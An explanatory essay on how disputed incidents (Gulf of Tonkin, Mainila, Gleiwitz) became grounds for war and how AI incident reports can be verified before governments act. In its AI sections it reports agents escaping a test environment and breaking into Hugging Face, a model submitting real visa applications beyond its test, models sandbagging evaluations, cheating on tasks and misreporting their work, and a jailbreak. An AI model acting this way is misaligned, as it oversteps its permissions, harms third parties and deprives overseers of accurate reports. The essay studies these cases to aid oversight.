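# Disputed incidents as grounds for war, and how reports of AI incidents can be verified before states act

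## How incident reports become grounds for state action

An incident report is any account of a harmful or alarming event that someone gives a government as a reason to act. It may come from a ship's captain, an intelligence agency, a newspaper or a company. States have gone to war or widened existing wars over such reports, some of which turned out to be wrong or are still disputed. The same problem arose with artificial intelligence in June 2026, when the United States restricted two AI models after officials heard of a way around the safeguards on one of them. Much from the older cases also applies to AI, but one large difference is that a private company usually holds the evidence about an AI system, whereas navies and intelligence services held most of the evidence about incidents involving warships.

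Three American cases supply most of the history.

| Date | Reported event | What the United States did | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 1898 | An explosion sinks the battleship *Maine* at Havana, in Spanish-ruled Cuba | Went to war with Spain in April | The cause |
| 7 December 1941 | Japanese aircraft attack the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii | Declared war on Japan the next day | What the US government knew beforehand |
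| 2 August 1964 | North Vietnamese torpedo boats attack the destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin | Sent a second destroyer to join the patrol | How far raids on the coast provoked it |
| 4 August 1964 | The two destroyers report another attack | Bombed North Vietnamese naval bases on 5 August; Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution on 7 August | Whether it took place |

The resolution gave President Lyndon Johnson nearly unlimited authority to use force in Southeast Asia. At the height of the war that followed, the United States had more than half a million troops there.

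### Four kinds of incident

A pretext is a stated reason for an action that a government wanted to take for other reasons. People tend to call any doubtful incident a pretext, but the word describes the government's motive, and the incident itself may be real. Someone checking a report needs to know what, if anything, was false about it. The incident may be staged or invented, it may be a mistake, it may be real but misdescribed, or it may be real and exploited.

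The standard examples of staged incidents come from the 1930s. On 18 September 1931 a small explosion damaged a Japanese-owned railway near the Chinese city of Mukden, now Shenyang. The Japanese army blamed Chinese soldiers and invaded Manchuria. Historians generally hold that Japanese troops set the charge themselves, although the US State Department's Office of the Historian mentions only speculation that mid-level Japanese officers planted it. German History in Documents and Images' *Alleged War Guilt* recounts that on the night of 31 August 1939 the SS, on Hitler's instructions, staged a series of Polish "provocations", including an attack on the German radio station at Gleiwitz. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. Alfred Naujocks, the SS man who led the Gleiwitz raid, later described it in an affidavit for the Nuremberg tribunal. He recalls in the trial transcript on the history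 site PHDN (1945) that Reinhard Heydrich, head of the Nazi security police, telephoned him at noon with the code word for an attack at eight that evening.

Accounts from both sides survive for the shelling of Mainila, a Soviet village on the Finnish border. On 26 November 1939 the Soviet government accused Finland of shelling its troops there, and four days later it invaded. Pravda's *Outrageous Provocation of Finnish Warmongers* (1939) gave a time (15:45) and reported seven shots, four dead and nine wounded. The established view is that the Red Army fired the shells itself, so the report's precision was little evidence that it was true. Finland's reply was easier to test. *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Thurston) to the Secretary of State*, a cable from the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow, relayed its contents to Washington. Finland said its frontier guards had seen the explosions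 and recorded them in their log book. It said the shots had come from the Soviet side, perhaps by accident during gunnery practice, and proposed that the border authorities of both countries investigate together. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, replied that the Finns were trying to mislead public opinion.

The reported attack of 4 August 1964 is best classed as a mistake, though the fit is imperfect. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, Hanyok used signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) from the files of the US National Security Agency and concluded that "no attack happened that night". He found that analysts had misread intercepts and that agency officials had then passed on only the material that fitted the Navy's story. He found no forged evidence and no conspiracy. Still, withholding contrary evidence makes a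 case less like an honest mistake and more like a pretext, and this one has never been fully settled. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense at the time, still thought the evidence for an attack convincing when he wrote his memoirs. The attack two days earlier was real, but officials described it poorly, presenting the *Maddox* as an innocent passer-by at a time when South Vietnamese commandos were raiding the same coast under an American plan.

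The *Maine* is best classed as a real event that people misdescribed. The ship blew up and 266 men died, and only the cause is disputed. The US Navy's court of inquiry concluded that it was sabotage but carefully avoided blaming the Spanish government. Spanish investigators, whom the Americans had refused to let examine the ship, concluded that the explosion came from inside. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Destruction of the U.S.S. Maine* gives most weight to a later study by Admiral Hyman Rickover, who favored a fire in a coal bunker that set off the ammunition stored next to it. If the court was right, its description was accurate and the *Maine* belongs in a different category. Even then, the Americans who used the finding to demand war blamed a culprit that the court had not named.

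Pearl Harbor is the hardest case to classify. Nobody disputes the attack or who carried it out. It counts as a real event exploited by a government only if President Franklin Roosevelt's administration knew the attack was coming and let it happen to bring a reluctant country into the Second World War. Most historians reject that claim. If they are right, Pearl Harbor fits none of the four kinds and serves here as a comparison, a true report that led to war. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 is a clearer case of exploitation. The murder was real, and leaders in Vienna used it as the occasion for a war against Serbia that some of them had wanted for years.

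### What the evidence in an AI case looks like

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of data to answer requests with text, code or images. A model by itself can only produce an answer, but an AI agent is a model with access to tools, so it can also run commands, open websites or send messages, often through many steps without anyone approving each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act as the one important difference from earlier models. For example, an agent can break into a computer rather than only explain to someone how to do it.

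A safety evaluation tests what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Some evaluations have an agent attack practice targets, and if the agent escapes the test environment, the test becomes an incident. A reassuring result is also limited evidence, because a model may detect that it is being tested and perform below its abilities. Bengio and colleagues want researchers to work on this problem.

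A log is a computer's time-stamped record of what happened on it, such as who logged in, which commands ran and what data left the machine. It serves the same purpose as the Finnish guards' book at Mainila but holds far more entries. Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, found an intruder in its systems in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff used AI to read a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours where they would normally have expected days.

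The victim of an intrusion and the developer of the model each hold the logs from the computers they run, and a government that wants to see them must usually ask for them or compel the company to hand them over. The intruder at Hugging Face turned out to be a group of agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Outside researchers needed OpenAI's cooperation to study what had happened. Three of them, from the independent organizations METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported.

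In 1898 the accusing government controlled the evidence, as the US Navy kept Spanish investigators away from the wreck of the USS Maine. In an AI case, the accusing government may instead have to rely on a company that has its own reasons to shape the account, and may lack the staff to check what the company provides.

Incidents are sometimes uncovered without data from the AI systems involved. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a cluster of incidents linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. National intelligence analysts, investigative journalists and independent media auditors uncovered the cluster without such data.

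### Four questions for any report

An incident report has to establish whether the event happened, what caused it, who was responsible, and how serious it was. Each needs its own evidence, and establishing one lends little support to the others. At Mukden, for example, an inspector who examined the track would have confirmed that there had been an explosion, but the lie was about who had set it off.

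A hypothetical case shows the same thing with AI. A city's water pumps stop for six hours. Engineers find logs showing that an AI agent entered the control system and shut the pumps down, and that the agent ran on a model from a company in a rival country. By evening a minister receives a report that the rival has attacked the city's water supply. The agent did cause the stoppage, but it was deployed by a security firm that the water company had hired to test its defenses. An employee of the firm had chosen the foreign model because it was cheap, then forgotten to put the live equipment off limits. The rival state was not involved. Every log entry in the report is genuine, but the logs identify only the agent's model, and the minister needs to know who deployed the agent.

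The Hugging Face intrusion came close to being a real example. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an autonomous agent had broken in and that it did not know which model had powered the agent. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own, according to the programmer Willison's (2026) chronology. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that the model had been a Chinese one from a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote. For the five days between the two announcements, nothing in Hugging Face's disclosure ruled out a Chinese model. A government that acted in those five days would have had reliable information that the intrusion happened, but none about who was behind it.

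People can agree on the facts of an event and still disagree about how serious it was. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization, reserves the term "AI incident" for actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for potential danger. A wider sense of "AI incident" also covers a serious risk of harm, and is more useful here because governments act on risks too. The American restrictions of June 2026 are an example. Officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, meaning a way of prompting it to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepted that a narrow technique might exist, but said the company had seen it find only a few minor software flaws, all of them already known, and that other public models could find the same ones. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's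 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quoted an unnamed senior official who complained that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns.

### The responses open to a state

A government that receives a doubtful report has to decide how and when to respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting too early, on thin evidence, and waiting until it is too late. How hard this choice is depends a good deal on the response the government is considering.

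Force means military action, from a single air strike to an invasion. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers whether a widening gap in AI capabilities could lead to strikes on an adversary's AI infrastructure, and notes that states' red lines are unclear. An accident might have the same result. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the policy researcher Chris Meserole, who warned that if one state's military AI caused an accident and another state mistook it for aggression, the two would find it exceedingly difficult to de-escalate.

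Sanctions cut particular people, companies or governments off from money or trade, usually by freezing their assets and forbidding others to deal with them. Because sanctions need a target, their usefulness depends on correctly identifying who was responsible.

Emergency regulation is a binding rule or order that an authority issues without the usual consultation, often for a limited time. American aviation regulators issued such an order in March 2019, grounding the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash. A regulator can act this way before it knows the cause if it is sure enough that the danger is real.

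Export controls require a company to get a license before it supplies certain goods or technology to foreigners. The United States imposed them on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a license. The letter covered any export or transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company complied by shutting both models off for all its customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explained that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, but never this broadly. The government published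 neither the order nor its reasons at the time, and Anthropic said that its copy contained no specific details of the security concern. Outsiders who wanted to check the jailbreak report had to start from the company's description of it.

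## Receiving a report and preserving the evidence

A government may learn of an AI incident because the law requires the developer to report it, the developer volunteers it, or someone else finds out. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, observed that the public had learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the businesses that AI agents had broken into. The absence of mandatory reports from that list is weak evidence that companies filed none, because the American state laws that require such reports keep them confidential.

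Some voluntary reports are easy to check. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May 2026 and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, and the department could compare the company's account with the applications in its own files.

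The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalty for companies that fail to disclose them, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

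Tips from competitors, press stories and intelligence reports usually come with less of the underlying record. A competitor that tests a public model and sends officials the results may be right, but it also gains if the government restricts that model, so officials should ask for the exact prompts and outputs as well as the conclusion. An intelligence agency may refuse to explain how it learned something. Press reports often repeat one another. Aydogan's article for the Turkish news agency Anadolu relayed a story by Axios, and an official who counted both would be counting one source twice. The OECD's public AI Incidents Monitor draws on news coverage, so an entry shows that the press reported an event, not that anyone verified it.

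### What the reporting laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires reports about "high-risk" systems, those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and medical devices. Three American states have laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
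|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | A "critical safety incident" (defined below) | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident" |
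| Deadline | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
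| Contents | The article has no list; the European Commission has drafted a template | Date; why the incident qualifies; a short, plain description; whether it involved internal use of a model | The same four items | The same four items |

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the EU's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. It left Article 73 out of the delay, so the duty to report incidents has applied since 2 August. It is less clear which systems this duty covers in practice, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed. The delay also covers the requirement that providers keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. For now, a company may have to report an incident without having been required to keep the records that would explain it.

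act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and that the Commission has said a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. They brought some definitions closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but New York's reporting deadline is much shorter. Illinois followed in July with a 72-hour deadline, which starts when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Under either rule,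 a company does not miss the deadline by being slow to notice an incident. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment about nine days before the company found evidence of it, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion probably did not count

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same words, and those words probably exclude the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the definition phrase by phrase. It covers these events:

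- theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or other unauthorized access to them, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

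OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited, so only the clause on deception could apply. Whether the agents deceived OpenAI is debatable. They got around its restrictions and looked for stolen test answers, but they may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exception for tests probably does not apply, since OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability and had not planned for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the catastrophic risk requirement was the hardest to meet, because a break-in with limited losses is far less serious than mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

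Covino and colleagues also judged that the intrusion was likely below all three states' thresholds. Only California's law was in force at the time, and GovAI noted that officials there said the incident did not meet its threshold. OpenAI did notify the European authorities. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that the EU's law made the intrusion reportable but might not cover future intrusions.

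One problem is that the state laws make the duty to report depend on questions an investigation might answer: whether a model was deceptive, or how much an incident raises the risk of catastrophe. A company therefore has to answer these questions before it knows whether to report. Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report events that are unexpected, that show advanced ability in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology, or that expose a security failure.

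Even when an incident must be reported, California's law requires little detail in the report. The list of required contents, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, does not include the model version, the prompts or the logs. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. An official who wants to verify the report must therefore ask for nearly all the evidence separately.

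### Proposals for wider reporting

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a broader trigger. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable risk, with evidence for each claim. For example, the developer might claim that the system cannot help a technically skilled person without security expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, even if it harmed no one.

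Under Ortega's proposal, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and then investigate the cause. Its investigators would have extensive "black-box" access, to send the system inputs and study its outputs, and some "white-box" access to its internal workings. The agency could then require all relevant developers to improve their security. Ortega modeled each part of the proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

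This would cover near misses that the state laws exclude. A working jailbreak, for example, would be reportable if the developer had claimed that its safeguards would stop it. But because the developer writes the claims, the agency would need to set minimum contents for each case. Otherwise, a vague case would produce few reportable incidents. Ortega also limited the proposal to systems already released to the public, so it would not have covered one of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI was still testing internally. Ortega noted, however, that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

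The objections to wider reporting concern its burden, secrecy and the number of reports. The staff who have to write a report may also be trying to contain the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a full report once the incident is over, with longer deadlines for events that need no emergency response. They also point out that when reporting is voluntary, the companies that disclose most attract the most scrutiny.

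Companies worry that reports will leak trade secrets or details of unfixed security flaws, so legislators have closed the reports to the public. California exempts its reports from public records requests, and even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted, as CalMatters (2025) reported. New York also exempts its reports from its records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). This protects companies but prevents outside experts from catching errors. In the Hugging Face case, many of the useful early questions came from academics, employees of rival companies and bloggers.

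The worry about too many trivial reports is also reasonable. METR, which tests frontier models, has found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt were reportable, officials would soon have more reports than they could read, and a government that already wanted to act would have many to cite as justification. Developers could instead report common events in periodic totals, and regulators could drop a category once they understood it. Regulators would then need the power to revise the rules without a new law each time.

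A common format would help officials compare reports from different countries. The OECD published one in 2025 with 29 criteria for describing an incident, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) cites it as work the EU seeks to align with. A shared form makes gaps and contradictions easier to spot, but a fully completed report can still be false.

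### Securing the evidence

Computers often delete old logs on a schedule, victims wipe and rebuild infected machines, and a developer may change a model within hours of learning about a problem. An official who receives a serious report should therefore act that same day, before deciding whether to believe it, and ask the victim, the developer and any cloud company whose computers ran the system to preserve the evidence. This request is easy to justify even when the evidence is weak, because it asks them only to keep records, not to hand them over.

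The logs should cover the incident and the period before it, and include any alerts from the developer's monitoring. Investigators should work on copies. They can calculate a hash of each original file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. They can later show that a copy is faithful by checking that its hash matches the original's.

The developer should also keep the exact version of the model. Companies often update a model or its safeguards without changing its public name. If someone reports a jailbreak on Monday and the company fixes it on Tuesday, the jailbreak will fail when tested on Wednesday, and the test won't show whether the report was true.

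A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the record should contain every prompt and response, including those from failed attempts. A jailbreak that worked once in 500 tries is a different finding from one that works every time. The record should also include any hidden instructions that the developer gave the model.

The configuration consists of the tools the model could use, its internet access and the safeguards that were switched on when it ran. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had turned off filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Arnold and Llerena list the design of the test environment, the prompts and the differences from public models among the facts outsiders still lacked. Without these facts, outsiders could not judge how likely the same behavior was in ordinary use.

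Someone should record who has handled each piece of evidence, when they received it and what they did with it. Courts call this record a chain of custody. It matters more when the developer has an interest in the outcome, because investigators may later need to show that an entry missing from the evidence was already missing when it was first collected.

Raw records should stay separate from summaries. Hugging Face's use of AI to read its logs was sensible in an emergency, but the AI's output was an interpretation of those logs. Each statement in such a summary should cite the log entries behind it so that someone else can check it. The checker should also look for what the summary left out, since omissions like those in the Gulf of Tonkin intelligence can mislead as badly as errors.

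A model's account of its own conduct also needs checking. A model asked why it did something can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with what happened inside it. Ortega noted in 2025 that no tool for examining a model's internals could reliably recover its reasons. A model may also misreport its work. METR described one that was supposed to update a web app and instead took a screenshot of a fake version. Investigators should keep such statements and compare them with the logs, as they would a statement from a person involved.

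The law gives only partial help with this. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as amended to July 2026, requires a provider to investigate a serious incident without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not need their permission. Because the wording covers investigations, it is unclear whether an emergency fix counts. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can order a provider to retain data and documents, and it can seal records during an inspection. Other authorities that receive a notice under Article 73 should ask at once for an unaltered copy of the system, because the provider may be free to change the system once it has notified them.

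## Did the event happen? The Gulf of Tonkin

Once investigators have secured the records, they can start with the simplest question, whether the reported event happened. On 4 August 1964 the American government got this wrong, and within 13 hours it had sent aircraft to bomb North Vietnam. Most of the once-secret record is now public, so outsiders can trace the mistake almost hour by hour.

### The real attack of 2 August

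The *Maddox* was one of several Navy destroyers that took turns collecting intelligence along the coast, each with a van of radio-intercept equipment lashed to its deck. The South Vietnamese commando raids, under OPLAN 34A, were a separate operation, and officials in Washington did not expect North Vietnam to connect the two. On the night of 30 July, commandos fired on the island of Hon Me, and the *Maddox* then began its patrol in the same waters.

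By 2 August American listening stations were picking up orders for an attack. Hanyok, the National Security Agency's own historian, found that the agency, which runs American signals intelligence, sent an urgent warning to commands across the region but left the *Maddox* off the address list. Other warnings did reach the ship. At about 15:05 local time it fired three warning shots as three torpedo boats approached, and a few minutes later it began firing to hit them. Jets from the aircraft carrier *Ticonderoga* also attacked the boats. The *Maddox* was left with one bullet hole. All three boats returned damaged, although both sides at first believed that one had sunk.

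The Johnson administration wrongly insisted that the North Vietnamese had fired first, but it answered with only a diplomatic protest. The intercepts included an order from naval headquarters in Haiphong not to fight by day, which suggested that North Vietnam had lost control of its boats. Secretary of Defense McNamara thought the attack might have been a local commander's impulse. A second attack two days later would be much harder to explain as an impulse.

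The *Maddox* went back on patrol with a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*. Captain John Herrick, who commanded both ships, warned that North Vietnam now considered itself at war with them. He also reported that the *Maddox*'s long-range air-search radar and the *Turner Joy*'s fire-control radar were not working. On the night of 3 August commandos shelled a radar station on the coast, and North Vietnam accused the destroyers of taking part.

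### The night of 4 August

| Time in the gulf (Greenwich plus 7 hours) | Event | Time from opening fire |
|---|---|---|
| 18:15, 4 August | The listening station at Phu Bai, South Vietnam, warns of a possible attack | 3 h 25 min before |
| 21:40 | Herrick reports that he has opened fire | 0 |
| 23:35 | The firing ends | 1 h 55 min after |
| 00:54, 5 August | Herrick reports doubts | 3 h 14 min after |
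| 02:33 | The National Security Agency issues a translation in which North Vietnam seems to report losing two ships | 4 h 53 min after |
| 07:00 | The Pacific command receives the order to strike | 9 h 20 min after |
| 10:30 | Carrier aircraft take off | 12 h 50 min after |

Phu Bai warned of naval action "possibly" against the patrol. An hour later, Herrick passed the warning on without that qualifier, describing a torpedo boat attack as imminent. From about 20:00 the destroyers picked up radar contacts, lost them and picked up others. At 21:34 one appeared 9,800 yards to the east, closing at nearly 40 knots. Over the next two hours the *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds, both ships turned to avoid what the crews took for more than two dozen torpedoes, and Herrick reported sinking two boats.

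An hour and twenty minutes after the firing stopped, he sent a different message: "Entire action leaves many doubts except for apparent attempted ambush at beginning." He suggested a thorough air search for wreckage in the morning. In a later message he added that the *Maddox* had never positively identified a boat.

Johnson had approved a strike within three hours of the end of the firing, but he still wanted proof. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, telephoned the Pentagon to say that many of the contacts and torpedoes looked doubtful, citing freak weather, over-eager sonar operators and the lack of sightings. According to *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (Hanyok, 2006), McNamara and Sharp discussed at around four in the afternoon, Washington time, whether there had been any attack. McNamara kept the strike order in force but said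 he would wait for a definite report. Sharp called back about an hour and a half later. He was still waiting to hear from the *Turner Joy*, but he had now seen the translation about two lost ships, and it had satisfied him. In another call he told a general at the Pentagon that it "pins it down better than anything so far", and McNamara let the strike go ahead.

Officials had drafted the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution in June. Congress passed it on 7 August, with no opposing votes in the House and two in the Senate.

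### What each kind of evidence could show

A sonar operator listening for a torpedo's propellers can also hear his own ship's. When the destroyers turned hard to dodge a reported torpedo, their rudders reflected the noise of their own propellers, and the operator reported another one. Herrick and his officers eventually realized that the evasive turns were producing new reports. The *Turner Joy*'s sonar never registered a torpedo. The reported total of more than two dozen torpedoes was also unlikely, because each North Vietnamese torpedo boat had two tubes, so firing that many would have taken at least 13 boats.

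Radar can detect an object and, if the contact lasts, show its speed and direction, but it cannot identify the object, and the sea was rough that night. Most of the contacts vanished after a few radar sweeps. Some disappeared the moment a shell seemed to hit them, whereas the boats on 2 August had taken several hits and stayed afloat. The man directing the *Maddox*'s main guns concluded that he had been shooting at high waves. The best contact of the night, at 21:34, was the "ambush" that Herrick still believed in. It turned away at 6,200 yards, and the *Maddox*'s crew took the turn for the end of a torpedo run, although North Vietnamese practice was to launch from under 1,000 yards.

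A few sailors thought they had seen a white streak in the water, a searchlight, or the lights of a boat's cockpit. They were looking into the dark after officers had told them to expect an attack. The pilots overhead had a better view, and one of them, James Stockdale, later wrote that he had seen "nothing but black sea and American firepower". Herrick blamed bad weather for the aircraft's failure to find any boats, but the pilots from the *Ticonderoga* could see the destroyers' wakes from 2,000 yards or more, and they saw no others. Their failure to see boats is therefore much stronger evidence that none were there than it would be if they had been unable to see the destroyers' wakes either.

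Wreckage would have been better evidence than any of this, but the order to strike reached the Pacific command at 07:00, before a daylight search could have settled much. Six weeks later, on 18 September, two other destroyers on the same kind of patrol fired nearly 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five boats. This time the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a search, which found no debris or oil slick. Johnson ordered no strike, though the military had begun planning one.

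### The intercepts

Unlike radar and sonar, intercepted messages can reveal what the other side intends and what it thinks has happened. Officials in Washington trusted the intercepts more than anything the ships reported. They relied on two intercepts, and Hanyok showed that analysts had misread both.

Phu Bai based its warning on the first part of a longer message, and nobody intercepted the rest. That part was an order for two patrol boats and a torpedo boat to make ready for "military operations", with no target named. The Vietnamese phrase, *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or, for a boat, a voyage. Navy analysts at San Miguel in the Philippines translated the same message and thought it was about refueling. They were much closer, because the North Vietnamese spent that night salvaging two torpedo boats damaged on 2 August. At 21:40, almost exactly when Herrick opened fire, Phu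 Bai reported that a tug was towing both boats, including the one in its warning.

The agency responded by looking for other attackers and suggested boats from Quang Khe, a base farther south. The patrol boats known to be stationed there carried no torpedoes, and Hanyok calculated that they would have had to exceed their top speed by 58 percent to reach the destroyers in time.

In the translation that convinced Sharp and McNamara, analysts had also wrongly joined two separate messages. In one, as San Miguel translated it, the sender reported shooting at two aircraft and said "we sacrificed two comrades", which fits the casualties of 2 August. In the other, which had its own serial number, the sender reported aircraft falling into the sea, but these were probably flares that American planes had dropped that evening or star shells from the destroyers. In the agency's combined version, the North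 Vietnamese had shot down two planes and sacrificed two ships, rather than two comrades.

The message about the comrades was also sent too early to be an account of the battle. A North Vietnamese operator had logged it for sending at 22:42, only an hour after the destroyers opened fire. It probably came from headquarters in Haiphong, so someone else must first have written a report, encrypted it and sent it there. Hanyok concluded that the original report was probably written no later than the first shots and could not describe how the fighting went. The agency's translation omitted the times of logging and interception. It reached Washington about three hours after the firing stopped, and officials naturally read it as the enemy's account of the battle.

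On 2 August the listening stations had picked up orders, position reports and talk between the North Vietnamese boats, but on 4 August they heard nothing of the kind. The last accurate position the North Vietnamese sent out for the destroyers, at 16:10, was already more than two hours old. The American ships detected no North Vietnamese radar during the supposed attack, though it is hard to see how small boats could have found them without it, at night and so far from land. On 6 August a North Vietnamese naval station sent out a summary of the recent fighting that covered 2 August and the American air strikes of 5 August but did not mention the night of 4 August.

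### What the agency left out

In the days after the strike, the agency issued summaries for officials, and in October 1964 it completed a chronology. Hanyok counted 59 intelligence products (reports, translations and alerts) related to the supposed attack. The chronology included six, all of which could be read as signs of North Vietnamese aggression. It left out the other 53, nearly 90 percent, including the reports of towing and salvage. When Senate committees investigated in 1968 and 1975, the agency based its answers on this chronology.

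Analysts also took fragments out of context in the summaries. One summary, issued on 6 August, claimed that intercepts showed "irrefutably" that North Vietnam had carried out a planned attack, and quoted a message as saying that "Khoai had met the enemy". Khoai was probably the commander of the torpedo boat squadron. The original message was an instruction about what a boat must do *when* it met the enemy, and Haiphong sent it more than two hours after the shooting ended.

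Hanyok did not think that anyone had ordered this. He found no memo setting out a plan, and the people involved insisted that they had not bent to the administration's wishes. They were also in a hurry. Fewer than ten people staffed the agency's crisis team, on shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of the linguists were barely out of language school. One of them recalled that the team had been unsure which attack the key message referred to and had in effect tossed a coin. Hanyok allowed for all this but noted that the selection went on until October, long after the rush was over. He thought that analysts and their managers believed in the attack and, when the evidence did not fit, made it fit. He called the story about Quang Khe "a vain attempt to cover the problem" of the towing report.

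Hanyok admitted that this is an inference from a pattern. It is still a better explanation than an order from the White House, because McNamara complained on 6 August that the agency's evidence was not enough for his purposes. The pressure from above was for speed. Ray Cline, then a deputy director of the CIA, recalled that everybody wanted the intercepts quickly and nobody wanted to give analysts time to study them.

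### The dispute inside the agency

Hanyok published the study in the agency's classified journal in early 2001. The researcher Matthew Aid requested it in April 2004, and the agency released it on 1 December 2005 with more than 140 other documents, according to the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005). The New York Times had reported a month earlier that senior officials were withholding the study because they feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence behind the Iraq war.

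Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy and records, wrote a reply within days, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that there had been no attack and that the translation had probably combined two messages, but he denied that anyone had skewed or withheld intelligence. He argued that the strike rested mainly on the crews' reports, and quoted McNamara, who told the Senate in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor". He described the October chronology as an internal history that few people saw. He also argued that Johnson knew about the confusion between comrades and boats, so the agency had evidently passed on its doubts. The original Vietnamese text of the key message is missing, but Giles said the agency routinely destroyed such material. He defended the Marines at Phu Bai on the grounds that most commanders would rather have a false warning than none.

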